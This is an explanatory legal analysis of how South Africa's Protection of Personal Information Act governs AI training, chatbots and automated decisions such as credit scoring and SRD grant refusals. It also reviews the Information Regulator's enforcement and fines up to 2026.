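# South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, automated decisions and AI

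## What is POPIA, and what does it require of someone who uses AI?

South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (Act 4 of 2013), known as POPIA, is the country's general data protection law. It gives effect to the right to privacy in section 14 of the Constitution and applies to both public and private bodies. POPIA does not mention artificial intelligence, and South Africa has no AI statute. But a company whose software learns from people's records is processing personal information under the Act, just as it would be if a clerk kept those records in paper files. Anyone who runs such a system must therefore work out their obligations from general rules about collecting, using and keeping information.

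### How the Act came into force

The President assented to the Act on 19 November 2013 and brought it into operation in stages. The definitions and the provisions creating the Information Regulator, the body that enforces the Act, started on 11 April 2014. Most of the rest, including every rule on how to handle information, started on 1 July 2020. These provisions had to wait until the Regulator was ready to use its powers, according to the Presidency's *Commencement of certain sections of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*. Section 114 gave organisations one more year, until 30 June 2021, to make their processing comply, which is why people date the Act's full force from July 2021.

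Section 58(2) took full effect later still. It forbids certain risky kinds of processing until the Regulator has reviewed them, but organisations already doing such processing when the Act commenced were temporarily exempt. The Information Regulator's *Amendment of Notice* ended that exemption on 1 February 2022.

The Regulator's first members took office on 1 December 2016. The Regulator is independent and accountable to the National Assembly. It also oversees the Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA), which gives people access to records held by the state and by private bodies. The President appoints its five members on the Assembly's recommendation, for at most five years at a time. Three members' terms expired on 30 November 2026. The next day, according to PressPortal's *South Africa Justice Committee Recommends Three Candidates for Information Regulator Appointments*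 (2026), Parliament's justice committee recommended Lebogang Stroom-Nzama, a full-time member under the previous chairperson, to lead the Regulator, and two others as ordinary members. Until the President makes the appointments, the Regulator has at most two members, fewer than the three that section 51 requires for a formal decision.

### Whom and what it covers

Suppose a South African bank trains a model on its customers' records and puts a generative AI chatbot (one that composes its own answers) in its app. The Act calls the customers data subjects, the people the information is about. The bank is the responsible party, because it decides why and how to process the information. A software company that runs the chatbot for the bank under a contract is an operator.

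Personal information is information about an identifiable living person. The Act's examples include identity numbers, medical history, location, private correspondence and other people's opinions of someone. The list is open, so a score that a model computes about a customer counts, as do the facts used to compute it. Unlike the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), POPIA also protects existing companies and other juristic persons where applicable. It therefore covers a small firm's overdraft history but not a dead customer's.

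Section 3 applies the Act to any responsible party domiciled in South Africa, and to a foreign one that uses automated or other means in the country, unless it uses them only to pass information through. The Act clearly covers the bank. A foreign AI developer that copies South Africans' posts using servers in another country is a doubtful case, because the test depends on where the equipment is, not where the people are. A complainant would have to argue that South African web servers or users' phones are means that the developer uses in the country.

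Section 6 then takes several things out:

- purely personal or household activity;
- information that someone has de-identified so thoroughly that nobody can re-identify it;
- national security and crime work by or for public bodies, to the extent that legislation contains adequate safeguards;
- the Cabinet, its committees and provincial executive councils;
- the judicial functions of the courts.

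Section 7 adds a partial exclusion for journalism, literature and art. The crime exclusion doesn't cover the bank's own fraud detection unless the bank is acting for a public body. The exclusion for de-identified information matters most for AI. To rely on it, the bank must remove anything that could be used, by a "reasonably foreseeable method", to identify the customer or to link the record to other identifying information. Deleting names is often not enough, because the dates, shops and amounts of a few card payments can single someone out.

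### Who is accountable, and on what ground

Chapter 3 of the Act sets out eight conditions for lawful processing, the first of which is accountability. Under section 8, the bank must make sure that all the conditions are met both when it decides on the purpose and means of processing and during the processing itself, so the legal work starts when someone proposes the model. The bank cannot shift the blame to its software, because a chatbot is not a separate legal entity under POPIA, as *Data Privacy Roundup 2026 Edition 2* (2026), a newsletter from the legal publisher Juta, notes. The supplier is an operator while it runs the model on the bank's instructions. If it keeps the conversations to train its own products, it is deciding on a purpose of its own, which makes it a responsible party too under the Act's definition.

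The second condition, processing limitation, starts with a general duty to process personal information lawfully and reasonably. Section 10 adds minimality, which means the information must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for its purpose. This conflicts with the habit of collecting everything and relying on training to pick out what is useful. A fraud model may well need the time, place and amount of each payment, but it probably doesn't need the customer's name. Similarly, a chatbot that tracks card deliveries probably doesn't need ten years of transactions.

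The bank must also have one of six grounds under section 11.

| Ground | How it might serve the bank | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Customers agree to the use of their chats for training | Withdraw it at any time |
| Necessary for a contract with the customer | The chatbot looks up a balance on request | No right to object under section 11 |
| An obligation that the law imposes | Checks that legislation demands of banks | No right to object under section 11 |
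| Protects the customer's legitimate interest | A warning about a suspicious payment | Object on reasonable grounds |
| A public body's public-law duty | Not open to a private bank | Object on reasonable grounds |
| Necessary for the legitimate interests of the bank or of a third party who receives the information | Training a model to improve service | Object on reasonable grounds |

A bank can rely on its contract with a customer to process personal information when answering a question about the customer's account. The contract does not cover training a language model on that information, because the bank can run the account without doing so. Consent must be voluntary, specific and informed, and the bank bears the burden of proving it. Most commercial training will therefore probably rely on the remaining ground, legitimate interests. Section 11(1)(f) contains no clause weighing the bank's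 interest against the customer's, but the word "necessary", the duty in section 9 not to infringe privacy, and the right to object all limit what the bank can do. If a customer objects on reasonable grounds relating to his or her own situation, the bank may no longer process that information unless legislation provides for the processing.

Section 12, the last in this condition, requires the bank to collect information directly from the customer. Its broad exceptions include information in a public record, information that the person has deliberately made public, and cases where direct collection "is not reasonably practicable". A developer who gathers text from the whole web could rely on the last exception, since nobody can ask millions of people individually. But the exceptions remove only the duty to collect directly, so the developer still needs a ground under section 11. The exception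 for information a person has deliberately made public also doesn't cover what a neighbour posted about them.

### Purpose, reuse and retention

The third condition, purpose specification, requires the bank to have a specific, explicitly defined and lawful purpose related to its functions. "Detecting card fraud" meets that standard, but "developing AI" almost certainly does not. This is a problem for general-purpose models, which appeal partly because nobody has to decide in advance how they will be used.

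The bank may keep records only as long as that purpose requires, unless a law, a contract, consent or its own reasonable need for lawful purposes justifies keeping them longer. But if the bank has used a record to make a decision about a customer, section 14(3) requires it to keep the record for any period that a law or code sets or, if there is none, long enough for the customer to ask to see it. A bank that deletes its chatbot logs every night may therefore break the Act if it used those logs to make a decision about a customer.

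Most of the trouble with training arises under the fourth condition, on further processing. The bank collected its customers' records to run accounts and loans, and now wants them for something else. Section 15 allows the new use only if it is compatible with the old purpose, and lists what the bank must consider:

- how closely the two purposes relate;
- the nature of the information;
- the consequences for the customer;
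- how the bank collected the information;
- any contractual rights and obligations.

Using old loan records to build a better model of loan defaults scores well on the first of these, but less well on consequences, because the model will help decide who gets credit. Using private customer support messages to train a chatbot that sells insurance scores badly on most of them.

Some reuse counts as compatible without any weighing, for example when the person consents or when the reuse is for historical, statistical or research purposes. A bank's data scientists may want to rely on the second exception, since the Act defines neither "research" nor "statistical". But the bank must ensure that the further processing is "solely" for such purposes and that it will not publish the information in identifiable form. An experiment to see whether a model can predict defaults might qualify. Once the bank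 uses the model to assess loan applications, it is hard to maintain that research was the only purpose.

### Accuracy, notice and security

The fifth condition, set out in section 16, requires reasonably practicable steps to keep personal information complete, accurate, not misleading and up to date. Generative models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. If the chatbot tells a customer that she is three months behind on her home loan when she is not, that is inaccurate personal information. The bank can reduce this risk, for instance by making the chatbot read from the live account and refuse to answer when it finds nothing. Section 16 requires such steps but not a guarantee of accuracy. If the chatbot misstates the bank's general interest rate, no personal information is involved, so the customer would have to rely on other law.

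Openness comes sixth. Before collecting information from a customer, the bank must take reasonably practicable steps to tell her:

- what it collects, and why;
- who the bank is and where to find it;
- whether she has to supply the information, and what follows if she does not;
- any law that requires or authorises the collection;
- any plan to send the information abroad, and the level of protection there.

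Where fairness in the circumstances requires it, the bank must also give the customer further details, such as who will receive the information and her rights to access it, to object and to complain to the Regulator. The bank need not repeat the notice when it later collects the same kind of information from her for the same purpose. If it starts training AI on chats it collected only to answer questions, it should therefore give new notice. Section 18 does not expressly require the bank to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. One could read that duty into the general language about further necessary information, but a drafter with chatbots in mind would have stated it expressly.

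The seventh condition, security, requires the bank to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, set up safeguards, check that they work and keep updating them. With a chatbot, one such risk is that a user tricks it into revealing someone else's account details. If that happens, an unauthorised person has acquired personal information, and section 22 requires the bank to notify both the Regulator and the affected customer as soon as reasonably possible. The supplier may process information only with the bank's knowledge or authorisation, must keep it confidential, and must warn the bank immediately if it suspects a breach. Section 21 requires a written contract that holds the supplier to the same security measures. The easiest way to break these rules is for an employee to paste a customer's file into a public chatbot for a quick summary, which gives the file to an outside company with which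 the bank may have no contract.

The Act is clearest in this area. Its security duty refers to foreseeable risks and requires the bank to keep up with new ones, so the duty does not need rewriting each time the technology changes.

### Access and correction

The last condition, data subject participation, lets a customer ask free of charge whether the bank holds information about her. She can also request the record or a description of it, and ask which third parties, or categories of third parties, have had access to the information. PAIA's grounds for refusal apply. The process is much the same for chat transcripts, training files and stored scores as for any database.

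She can then ask the bank to correct or delete information that is inaccurate, irrelevant, excessive, out of date, incomplete, misleading or unlawfully obtained, or to destroy a record that it no longer has authority to keep. She does not have a right to have anything deleted on demand. The bank may make the change or give her credible evidence that the information is right. If they cannot agree and she asks for it, the bank must attach a note that she requested a correction. The Information Regulator's *Amendment of the Regulations Relating to the Protection of Personal Information, 2018* (2025) tightened the procedure. According to the law firm Michalsons, correction requests are now free, and the bank has 30 days to respond.

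Alongside these conditions, section 71 separately limits decisions that rest solely on automated profiling.

### Sensitive information and children

The Act allows the processing of ordinary personal information under certain conditions, but prohibits the processing of special personal information unless an exception applies. Special personal information covers religious or philosophical beliefs, race or ethnic origin, trade union membership, political persuasion, health, sex life, biometric information and alleged criminal behaviour. Section 27 lifts the prohibition for, among other things, consent, the exercise of a legal right, certain research in the public interest, and information that the person has deliberately made public. The bank's legitimate interests are not an exception, so it cannot rely here on the ground that justifies most training on ordinary personal information.

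Banks hold more of this information than they may realise. A monthly debit order to a union reveals membership, and a payment to an oncology practice reveals a good deal about health. A customer may also tell the bank's chatbot, unprompted, that she missed an instalment because she was in hospital. The bank then holds health information and needs consent or another exception before it trains a model on the transcript. It can filter out such passages, though imperfectly.

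Biometric information, such as a voiceprint for logging in, has an extra exception in section 33 for responsible parties who obtained it "in accordance with the law". Read literally, this comes close to allowing whatever the law already allows. To find out whether its lending model treats black applicants worse, the bank needs to know, or estimate, which applicants are black. Section 29 allows the processing of information about race where it is essential for identifying people and serves to comply with measures that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. A bias audit fits the purpose of section 29 but may not satisfy its wording, because the Act joins the two requirements with "and", and an audit does not identify anyone.

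Children, meaning people under 18 who cannot legally act without assistance, have similar protection. The bank may not process their information without prior consent from a parent or other competent person, unless one of a few exceptions applies. The bank's own interests are again not an exception. A chatbot on a public website cannot reliably detect whether a user is a child.

### Sending data to a model abroad

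Many South African companies that use a generative model rent it from a foreign provider. If the bank's chatbot sends each question to a data centre in the United States, every message containing a customer's details could fall under section 72, which restricts transfers to a third party in a foreign country. The Act does not define "third party", but section 72 mentions operators when it describes transfers within a corporate group, so a hosting company very likely counts as one. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines in Johannesburg avoids this issue because the messages stay in the country.

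The transfer is lawful on any of five grounds. The first is that the recipient is subject to a law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement that provides adequate protection. The second is that the customer consents. The third and fourth are that the transfer is necessary for the bank's contract with the customer, or for a contract with someone else in the customer's interest. The fifth is that the transfer benefits a customer whose consent the bank cannot practicably obtain but who would probably give it. In practice, the binding agreement is the natural choice. The agreement must contain principles substantially similar to POPIA's conditions and a similar restriction on passing the data to a third country. It should also cover customers that are companies, because the standard in section 72 includes juristic persons where applicable, and a foreign privacy law that protects only human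 beings may leave them out.

Some processing needs the Regulator's approval in advance. Section 57 lists, among other things:

- credit reporting;
- reusing identifiers such as account numbers for a new purpose in order to link data with other organisations' data;
- sending special personal information or children's information to a country without adequate protection.

The organisation must notify the Regulator and wait for its answer. The Regulator has four weeks to say whether it will investigate further, and at most another 13 weeks to carry out that investigation. If the Regulator misses the deadline, the organisation may presume a favourable answer.

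The bank in the example is exempt from all of this, because section 57 does not apply where a code of conduct is in force for the sector. A code is a set of binding rules that the Regulator issues for an industry or activity. The banking code took effect on 4 November 2022 and is due for review in November 2027, according to the Information Regulator's *Codes of conducts*. A lender not covered by any code would have to check whether it needs approval before sending the same health records to the same foreign model.

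Banks face lighter oversight in place of prior approval. In the Banking Association South Africa's *Annual Regulatory Report* (2026), 26 member banks attested that they complied with the code, which covers 15 areas, including automated decision-making. The financial ombud closed 12 privacy complaints, three of them in the customer's favour, after 78 days on average. The complaints were about matters like wrong contact details, debt collection and marketing. This is weak evidence that banks handle AI well, because the banks report on their own compliance and customers are unlikely to complain about a training run they don't know about.

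### Deleting a person from a trained model

Suppose, finally, that a customer shows that the bank obtained some of her information unlawfully, and asks the bank to delete it. The bank can erase the rows in its database and training files, but it cannot delete her record from the model in the same way. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of numerical weights in response to each example, and no particular weight holds her record. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without her record.

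Whether the Act requires this depends on whether the model is itself a record of her personal information. There is a decent textual argument that it can be, because the definition of "record" includes material "subsequently derived" from stored information, in any form, and the weights are derived from the training files and under the bank's control. But the record must still concern an identifiable person, and a simple credit model with forty coefficients reveals nothing about one customer out of a million. Large language models, however, sometimes memorise passages and repeat them when given the right prompt. If a reasonably foreseeable method can extract her details, the bank cannot call the model de-identified. The legal answer may therefore differ between models, and the bank would have to test its own.

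If the model does hold her information, the bank must delete it "as soon as reasonably practicable". That wording gives the bank some leeway on timing, but section 24 has no exception for cost. A filter that stops the chatbot from mentioning her may not be enough, because section 14 requires the bank to destroy records it may no longer keep in a way that prevents their reconstruction, and a filter leaves the weights unchanged. If a correction is disputed, a note of the dispute must always stay attached to the information, and a model has nowhere to attach one. A careful bank would keep its customers' details out of the weights from the start and let the chatbot look them up in a database, where the bank can still correct and delete them.

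## When does section 71 forbid a decision made by a machine alone?

Under section 71, a person "may not be subject" to a decision that has legal consequences for her, or affects her to a substantial degree, if the decision rests solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile of her. The exceptions in section 71(2) allow many of these decisions, probably including most automated lending.

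Parliament wrote POPIA to conform with the European Union's 1995 data protection directive (Leipsig, 2024, *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*). Section 71 closely follows Article 15 of that directive. The EU has since replaced the directive with the GDPR and rewritten the rule, but South Africa still has one based on the earlier version.

### The four tests

Section 71(1) applies only to a decision that has a serious enough effect and rests solely on automated processing meant to provide a profile.

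The Act does not define "decision", which leaves the status of a credit bureau's score unclear. The bureau calculates the score, and the bank then lends or refuses to lend. On a plain reading, the score is the profile and the bank's answer is the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a case about a German credit bureau, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise the bureau could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the bureau calculated the score.

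South African courts may give some weight to EU rulings, though these do not bind them. One of POPIA's stated purposes is to regulate processing "in harmony with international standards", and section 39 of the Constitution allows courts to consider foreign law when they interpret the Bill of Rights.

The effect can be good or bad. Approving a loan has legal consequences, because the customer now owes money. Refusing one leaves her legal position much as it was, so section 71 covers a refusal only if it affects her "to a substantial degree". *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) found no South African case that interprets this phrase. European guidance on the similar words in the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of a significant effect. Personalised shopping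 recommendations probably would not affect someone enough to qualify.

Novazi also asks whether the customer's own view should decide if an effect is substantial. An objective test seems more workable, because a bank has to know in advance which of its systems the section covers. But the test should still take account of the customer's circumstances, since being refused a R500 overdraft may inconvenience one customer and leave another without food for a week. The Act's list of examples (work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, preferences and conduct) grammatically describes the profile, so it does not help to determine which effects are substantial, although Novazi treats it as a guide to this.

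The profile test makes section 71 narrower than the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions whether or not they involve profiling. If a bank's website rejects an application because the identity number is missing a digit, section 71 does not apply, because the software has not assessed the applicant. Estimating how likely she is to repay is clearly profiling. It is less clear whether looking up a single fact about her, such as whether she already receives a state benefit, counts as profiling.

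### Does a rubber stamp take a decision outside the section?

Novazi worries mainly about the word "solely". An organisation could have a clerk at the end of an automated process approve whatever the computer recommends, and then argue that a human made the decision. Novazi treats this as a loophole and notes in passing that section 71 applies only where no human is involved.

Section 71 can be read to cover a decision that a person formally approves, because it depends on what the decision is based on. If a clerk sees only a score and an "approve" button, the score is still the only basis for the decision. Section 3(3) also requires an interpretation that gives effect to the Act's purpose of protecting people's information, and section 71 would protect very little if any employer could avoid it by having an employee approve scores without considering them. European data protection authorities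 take the same approach in their guidelines on the GDPR, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

A loan officer who reads the payslips, phones the applicant and sometimes overrules the score takes the decision outside section 71. The case is harder when an officer has full authority to overrule the score but only two minutes for each file. Novazi cites the scholar Ben Green, who argues that human reviewers often lack the time, expertise or incentive to correct an algorithm. A court would need evidence of what the officers see, how long they take and how often they disagree with the machine. A low rate of disagreement would not prove much, because even careful officers would rarely disagree with a very accurate model.

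### Prohibition or right to object

If section 71 only gives people a right to object, a bank may let its software decide until somebody complains, but if it is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for an exception before it starts using the software. The difference is large in practice because few people know when a machine has assessed them.

The wording of section 71 supports reading it as a prohibition more clearly than Novazi suggests. Novazi prefers that reading, but thinks the wording could support either a prohibition or a right, and ends by suggesting a blend of the two. Novazi quotes the section as giving a person "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, but that is the GDPR's wording. The Act says "may not be subject". The 1995 directive also referred to granting a right, so South Africa's drafters had that wording available and chose a stricter phrase.

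Section 71 is a prohibition with exceptions rather than a right to object, and other parts of the Act also support this reading. Section 5, which lists people's rights, uses the word "object" for direct marketing and for processing under section 11. It deals with automated decisions in a separate paragraph that does not mention objecting. Section 73 treats non-compliance with section 71 as an interference with a person's information, whether or not that person objected first. The law firm CMS likewise advises that using automated tools to assess someone's creditworthiness is generally not permitted unless an exception applies.

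### The exceptions

A solely automated decision is lawful under section 71(2) in any of these situations:

- the responsible party took it in connection with concluding or carrying out a contract, and the person's request was met;
- the responsible party took it in connection with such a contract, and took appropriate measures to protect the person's legitimate interests;
- a law or code of conduct governs the decision and specifies appropriate measures.

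Consent is not one of section 71's exceptions. Novazi's article includes "explicit consent" among them at one point, but that exception belongs to the GDPR, and an earlier passage lists POPIA's exceptions correctly. A clause in a bank's terms and conditions in which customers agree to automated decisions therefore does not exempt the bank from section 71.

Section 71(3) explains what "appropriate measures" means, but only for the contract exception. The bank must let the customer make representations about the decision and give her enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. The section does not expressly require a human to read what she writes. One can argue that an opportunity to make representations is worthless if nobody considers them, and a court would probably agree. The GDPR, by contrast, expressly gives people a right to human intervention.

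| | POPIA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | People and, where applicable, companies | People only |
| Must there be a profile? | Yes | No |
| Contract exception | The decision has a connection with a contract | The decision is necessary for a contract |
| Explicit consent | Not an exception | An exception |
| Safeguards under the contract exception | Representations, and information about the logic | Human intervention, and a chance to give a view and contest the decision |
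| Duty to tell people about automated decisions | Not express | Express |

POPIA is thus stricter than the GDPR on consent and looser on contracts.

### Two loan applications

Suppose a customer applies on her bank's app for a loan of R50,000 over three years, and the software scores her and approves the loan within seconds. This meets all four tests: it is a decision, it creates a debt, no human took part, and the software assessed her creditworthiness. But she got what she asked for, so the first exception applies and the bank owes her no explanation under section 71.

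If the software offers her R30,000 instead, or a higher interest rate than she applied for, the bank has not met her request. It then needs another exception, even though it would probably record the application as approved.

If the software turns her down, the better view is that the refusal is still connected with "the conclusion or execution of a contract", because the bank was deciding whether to conclude one. The bank may therefore let its software refuse her, provided that it takes the two measures in section 71(3) or complies with a code that specifies suitable ones. It could be argued that a refusal has no such connection because there is no contract. But that reading would forbid automated refusals unless a law or code covered them. The second exception would also rarely apply, since people who want to make representations have usually been refused something.

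### What the bank has to explain

Novazi finds no express right to an explanation in POPIA but argues that one can be inferred. Such an explanation could mean three things: a general account of the system before it makes a decision, a general account afterwards, or the reasons for a particular decision. Scholars have argued for years over which of these the GDPR requires. Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, whom Novazi cites, maintain that the GDPR's duties to inform people cover only how a system works in general.

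POPIA's wording is more helpful to the customer here, because the bank must give her enough information about how it processed "the information relating to him or her" to let her make representations about the decision. A bank that relies on section 71(3) therefore has to explain the individual decision. Saying "We consider your income and repayment history" would not be enough. If the customer learns that the system counted two missed payments on a clothing account in March, she can reply that the account belongs to someone else with the same name.

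In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the GDPR's right of access. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. A formula or computer code is not enough. (The court ruled on 27 February 2025, not in March 2024 as Novazi states.) A South African lender would struggle to meet either standard if its model were so complex that its own staff could not say why it refused someone.

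However, section 71 gives the customer no right to an explanation if the bank granted her request, or if a loan officer played a real part in refusing it, no matter how heavily the officer relied on the score. If a code governs the decision, she is entitled to whatever the code provides.

The customer also has to know that a machine made the decision. Leipsig found no duty to tell her in section 71 or in section 18, which covers notice when an organisation collects information. Novazi reads both sections as requiring notice of automated decisions, but Leipsig is right that neither expressly requires it. Leipsig goes too far, though, in concluding that a bank relying on the contract exception need not tell the customer that she may make representations, because a bank that doesn't tell her has hardly provided an "opportunity" to make them.

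### Credit bureaus and codes of conduct

Section 57 supports section 71 by requiring prior authorisation for credit reporting, which lets the Regulator examine how a bureau handles information before any lender relies on the result. But a code of conduct lifts that requirement, and credit bureaus, like banks, have had one since November 2022.

Some credit bureaus may be able to avoid both prior authorisation and their sector's code. The Information Regulator's register of codes shows that the Credit Bureau Association, which applied for the bureaus' code, represents 30 of the 44 registered bureaus. In announcing the codes, the Information Regulator (2022) described them as binding on the members of the two associations that had applied for them. Section 57(3), however, lifts prior authorisation wherever a code is in force "in a specific sector", without mentioning membership. The other 14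 bureaus could argue that the code exempts them from authorisation but does not bind them, because they never joined the association. The Regulator could answer that a bureau can't rely on the code for the exemption without being bound by it, but the Act does not clearly say so.

Section 60(4) requires a code to include measures for information matching programmes, which compare sets of records about people, "or" for protecting people's interests where automated decisions are concerned. A code that covered only matching would therefore satisfy the literal wording, although lawyers often describe the section as requiring every code to deal with automated decisions.

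Leipsig found no approved code that explains what appropriate measures are. This contradicts the Regulator's announcement that both codes outline how to protect people's legitimate interests where automated decisions affect them. Leipsig's criticism of the Act itself is better supported. Section 71(2)(b) leaves the measures to a law or code, and section 60(4) requires a code to specify measures for the decisions mentioned in section 71, but neither provision sets a minimum. The Regulator could therefore approve a code that gives a refused applicant more or less protection than section 71(3) would.

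### A grant refused by an automated check

The state cannot rely on the contract exceptions when it refuses someone a benefit. The most important South African example is the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for adults under 60 with little or no income. The grant was worth R370 a month in early 2025. The income threshold was R624 a month. People had to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) could check their means against government databases and with their banks.

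In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged this system in the Pretoria High Court. They argued that the automated bank check shows how much money reached an account but not why, so a loan from a cousin can look like income. The databases also had errors, and the two groups cited a 2021 research report suggesting that old employment data caused 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people to be wrongly rejected. People who were refused could appeal within 90 days, but the regulations barred evidence that was not in the original application.

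Under section 71, losing a statutory benefit through such a refusal is a legal consequence, and the decision is solely automated if no official looks at the result. It is less clear whether the refusal meets the profile test. An estimate of someone's means resembles an assessment of creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a profile, and the list is not exhaustive. But SASSA could argue that it was only comparing records, which the Act calls information matching and mentions separately from automated decisions in section 60(4). That argument is stronger for a simple search of a benefits register than for a bank check that treats deposits as evidence of a person's means.

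If the refusal meets all four tests, the state has to show that a law governs it and specifies appropriate measures. The grant regulations are presumably a law, and they provided for an appeal to an independent tribunal. But an appeal without new evidence does little for someone refused because the database is wrong. Section 3(2) also makes this harder for the state, because POPIA overrides other legislation on processing personal information where the two are materially inconsistent.

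Nobody seems to have raised this in court. The applicants relied on the Constitution, mainly the right to social assistance in section 27. POPIA does not appear in the orders they sought, or in the arguments and legislation that the judge, Twala, sets out before turning to the merits.

They won anyway, and on 23 January 2025 the court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised automated bank verification, according to Polity's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The court found the bank and database checks unlawful and designed to exclude eligible people, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). Refused applicants must also be able to bring new evidence on appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025).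 The state had already conceded in court that its appeal process was too narrow.

The National Treasury defended bank verification as a reliable way to protect limited public money. Cost is relevant under section 27, which obliges the state to act "within its available resources", but section 71 contains no exception for cost or for preventing fraud. Section 71 would therefore have given the applicants a different kind of argument, though it would have won them less. SASSA could have complied by having an official make a real decision on each file, and that official could still have counted the cousin's loan as income.

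The state appealed, and the case came before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The appeal is unlikely to settle what section 71 means, because the parties argued the case in the High Court on constitutional grounds.

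## How has the Information Regulator enforced the Act?

The Regulator can order an organisation to stop breaking POPIA, but it can fine only those it accuses of an offence, and most breaches of the Act are not offences. The Regulator's enforcement powers took effect on 1 July 2021. Since then it has imposed at least seven fines totalling R11.8 million. Two government departments account for R10 million of that, and neither has paid anything.

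### From complaint to fine

Under South Africa's Act, an ordinary case runs like this:

1. Someone complains in writing, or the Regulator opens a case on its own initiative.
2. The Regulator investigates. It can summon witnesses, demand records and, with a warrant, search premises.
3. It may refer the case to its Enforcement Committee, which makes a finding and recommends what to do.
4. If the Regulator is satisfied that the organisation has interfered with someone's personal information, it may serve an enforcement notice, ordering the organisation to take certain steps or stop certain processing.
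5. The organisation complies within the time that the notice allows (the remedy period), or appeals to the High Court within 30 days.
6. If it does neither, it commits an offence, and the Regulator can serve an infringement notice with a fine of up to R10 million.
7. The organisation has 30 days to pay, arrange instalments or choose a criminal trial. If it does nothing, the Regulator can file the fine with a court, which gives it the force of a civil judgment.

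Section 73 defines interference as a breach of the eight conditions, of a code of conduct or of certain other sections, including section 71 on automated decisions.

Anyone may complain to the Regulator, not only the person whose information is involved. The Regulator amended its regulations in April 2025 to make this explicit for people acting in the public interest, and to set out how an offender can arrange to pay a fine in instalments. The Act already allowed both, so these changes are mainly procedural. The Regulator may still drop a complaint if the complainant has too little personal interest in it or has not first used the complaints procedure in the relevant sector's code, so bank customers would normally start with the procedure in the banking code.

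The Regulator can also assess whether a particular use of information complies with the Act, on its own initiative or at someone's request. This is useful for AI because the Regulator can examine a scoring system even if the people it scores don't know it exists and so can't complain. Under section 91(3), the resulting report is equivalent to an enforcement notice. The Regulator has argued that it can therefore skip the Enforcement Committee after an assessment. Section 91(3) supports that reading, but section 95 requires the Regulator to consider the committee's recommendation before serving an enforcement notice, and no court seems to have settled the point.

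An appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice until the appeal ends. The Regulator can demand compliance in as little as three days if it gives reasons why the matter is urgent. The High Court can reconsider the facts as well as the law.

### Which breaches are offences?

Only a court can send someone to prison, and only for one of the offences in the Act.

| Offence | Longest prison term |
|---|---|
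| Failing to comply with an enforcement notice | 10 years |
| Obstructing the Regulator, or giving it false evidence under oath | 10 years |
| Serious or persistent mishandling of customers' account numbers | 10 years |
| Obtaining, disclosing or selling account numbers without permission | 10 years |
| Starting processing that needs prior authorisation without getting it | 12 months |
| Making a false statement in reply to the Regulator's demand for information | 12 months |
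| Obstructing a search, ignoring a summons, or breaching the confidentiality duty of the Regulator's own staff | 12 months |

Administrative fines also require one of these offences. A company that trains a model on private messages without a lawful ground breaks the Act, but it commits no offence until it ignores an order to stop. The same applies to a clinic that leaks its patients' records.

The same applies to a breach of section 71. If a bank's software refuses loans and the bank gives applicants no chance to make representations, the Regulator can order the bank to stop. If the bank complies within the remedy period, the Regulator can't fine it, however many people the software has already refused. A bank whose chatbot leaked account numbers could face a fine at once, because mishandling them is an offence. But that offence covers only the conditions in Chapter 3 of the Act, and section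 71 is in Chapter 8.

Those people could sue under section 99, which lets a person claim damages for any interference without proving intent or negligence, or ask the Regulator to sue on her behalf. The court can compensate her for financial loss and other harm, and can add aggravated damages. But she would have to show that the breach caused her loss, which is difficult if a loan officer would also have refused her. The bank could also argue that compliance was "not reasonably practicable", or that she consented. A consent clause in the bank's terms might therefore defeat her claim for damages, even though consent does not make an automated decision lawful under section 71.

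### The fines so far

Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines* that the Regulator went through its fines at a briefing on 31 August 2026. The table lists those fines and the one that followed in October. A dash marks a detail that Mzekandaba did not report.

| Year | Target | Breach | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Department of Justice | Did not comply with an order about its security, which included a lack of antivirus software | R5 million | No money received by September 2026 |
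| 2024 | Department of Basic Education | Did not comply with an order to stop publishing exam results | R5 million | High Court set it aside; Regulator seeking to appeal |
| — | Blouberg municipality | — | R500,000 | Court halved it to R250,000 |
| — | Electoral Commission | — | R100,000 | Paid |
| — | Lancet Laboratories | — | R100,000 | Paid |
| — | FT Rams Consulting | Direct marketing | R100,000 | Still in progress in September 2026 |
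| 2026 | First National Bank | Exposed customers' account numbers | R1 million | 30 days to pay, arrange instalments or choose a trial |

Blouberg did not pay, so the Regulator went to court, which found the fine too high for a first offence and reduced it. Section 109 gives a fine the force of a judgment as soon as the Regulator files it, but the reduction suggests that courts will assess the amount themselves.

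Pansy Tlakula, then the Regulator's chairperson, blamed the remedy period for the poor results. "The weakness in POPIA is the grace period," she told the briefing. Public bodies tend to comply within that period, so the Regulator has nothing to fine them for.

Tlakula's complaint explains why there are so few fines, but not why the largest ones remain unpaid. The Regulator fined both departments because they had not complied in time, and litigation has since held up payment. The Act gives companies the same remedy period as public bodies. Losing a fine against a government department may not matter much, because fines go into the National Revenue Fund and the state would be paying itself. The remedy period is a bigger problem with companies, which can break the Act until the Regulator notices and then stop, paying nothing except any damages they owe.

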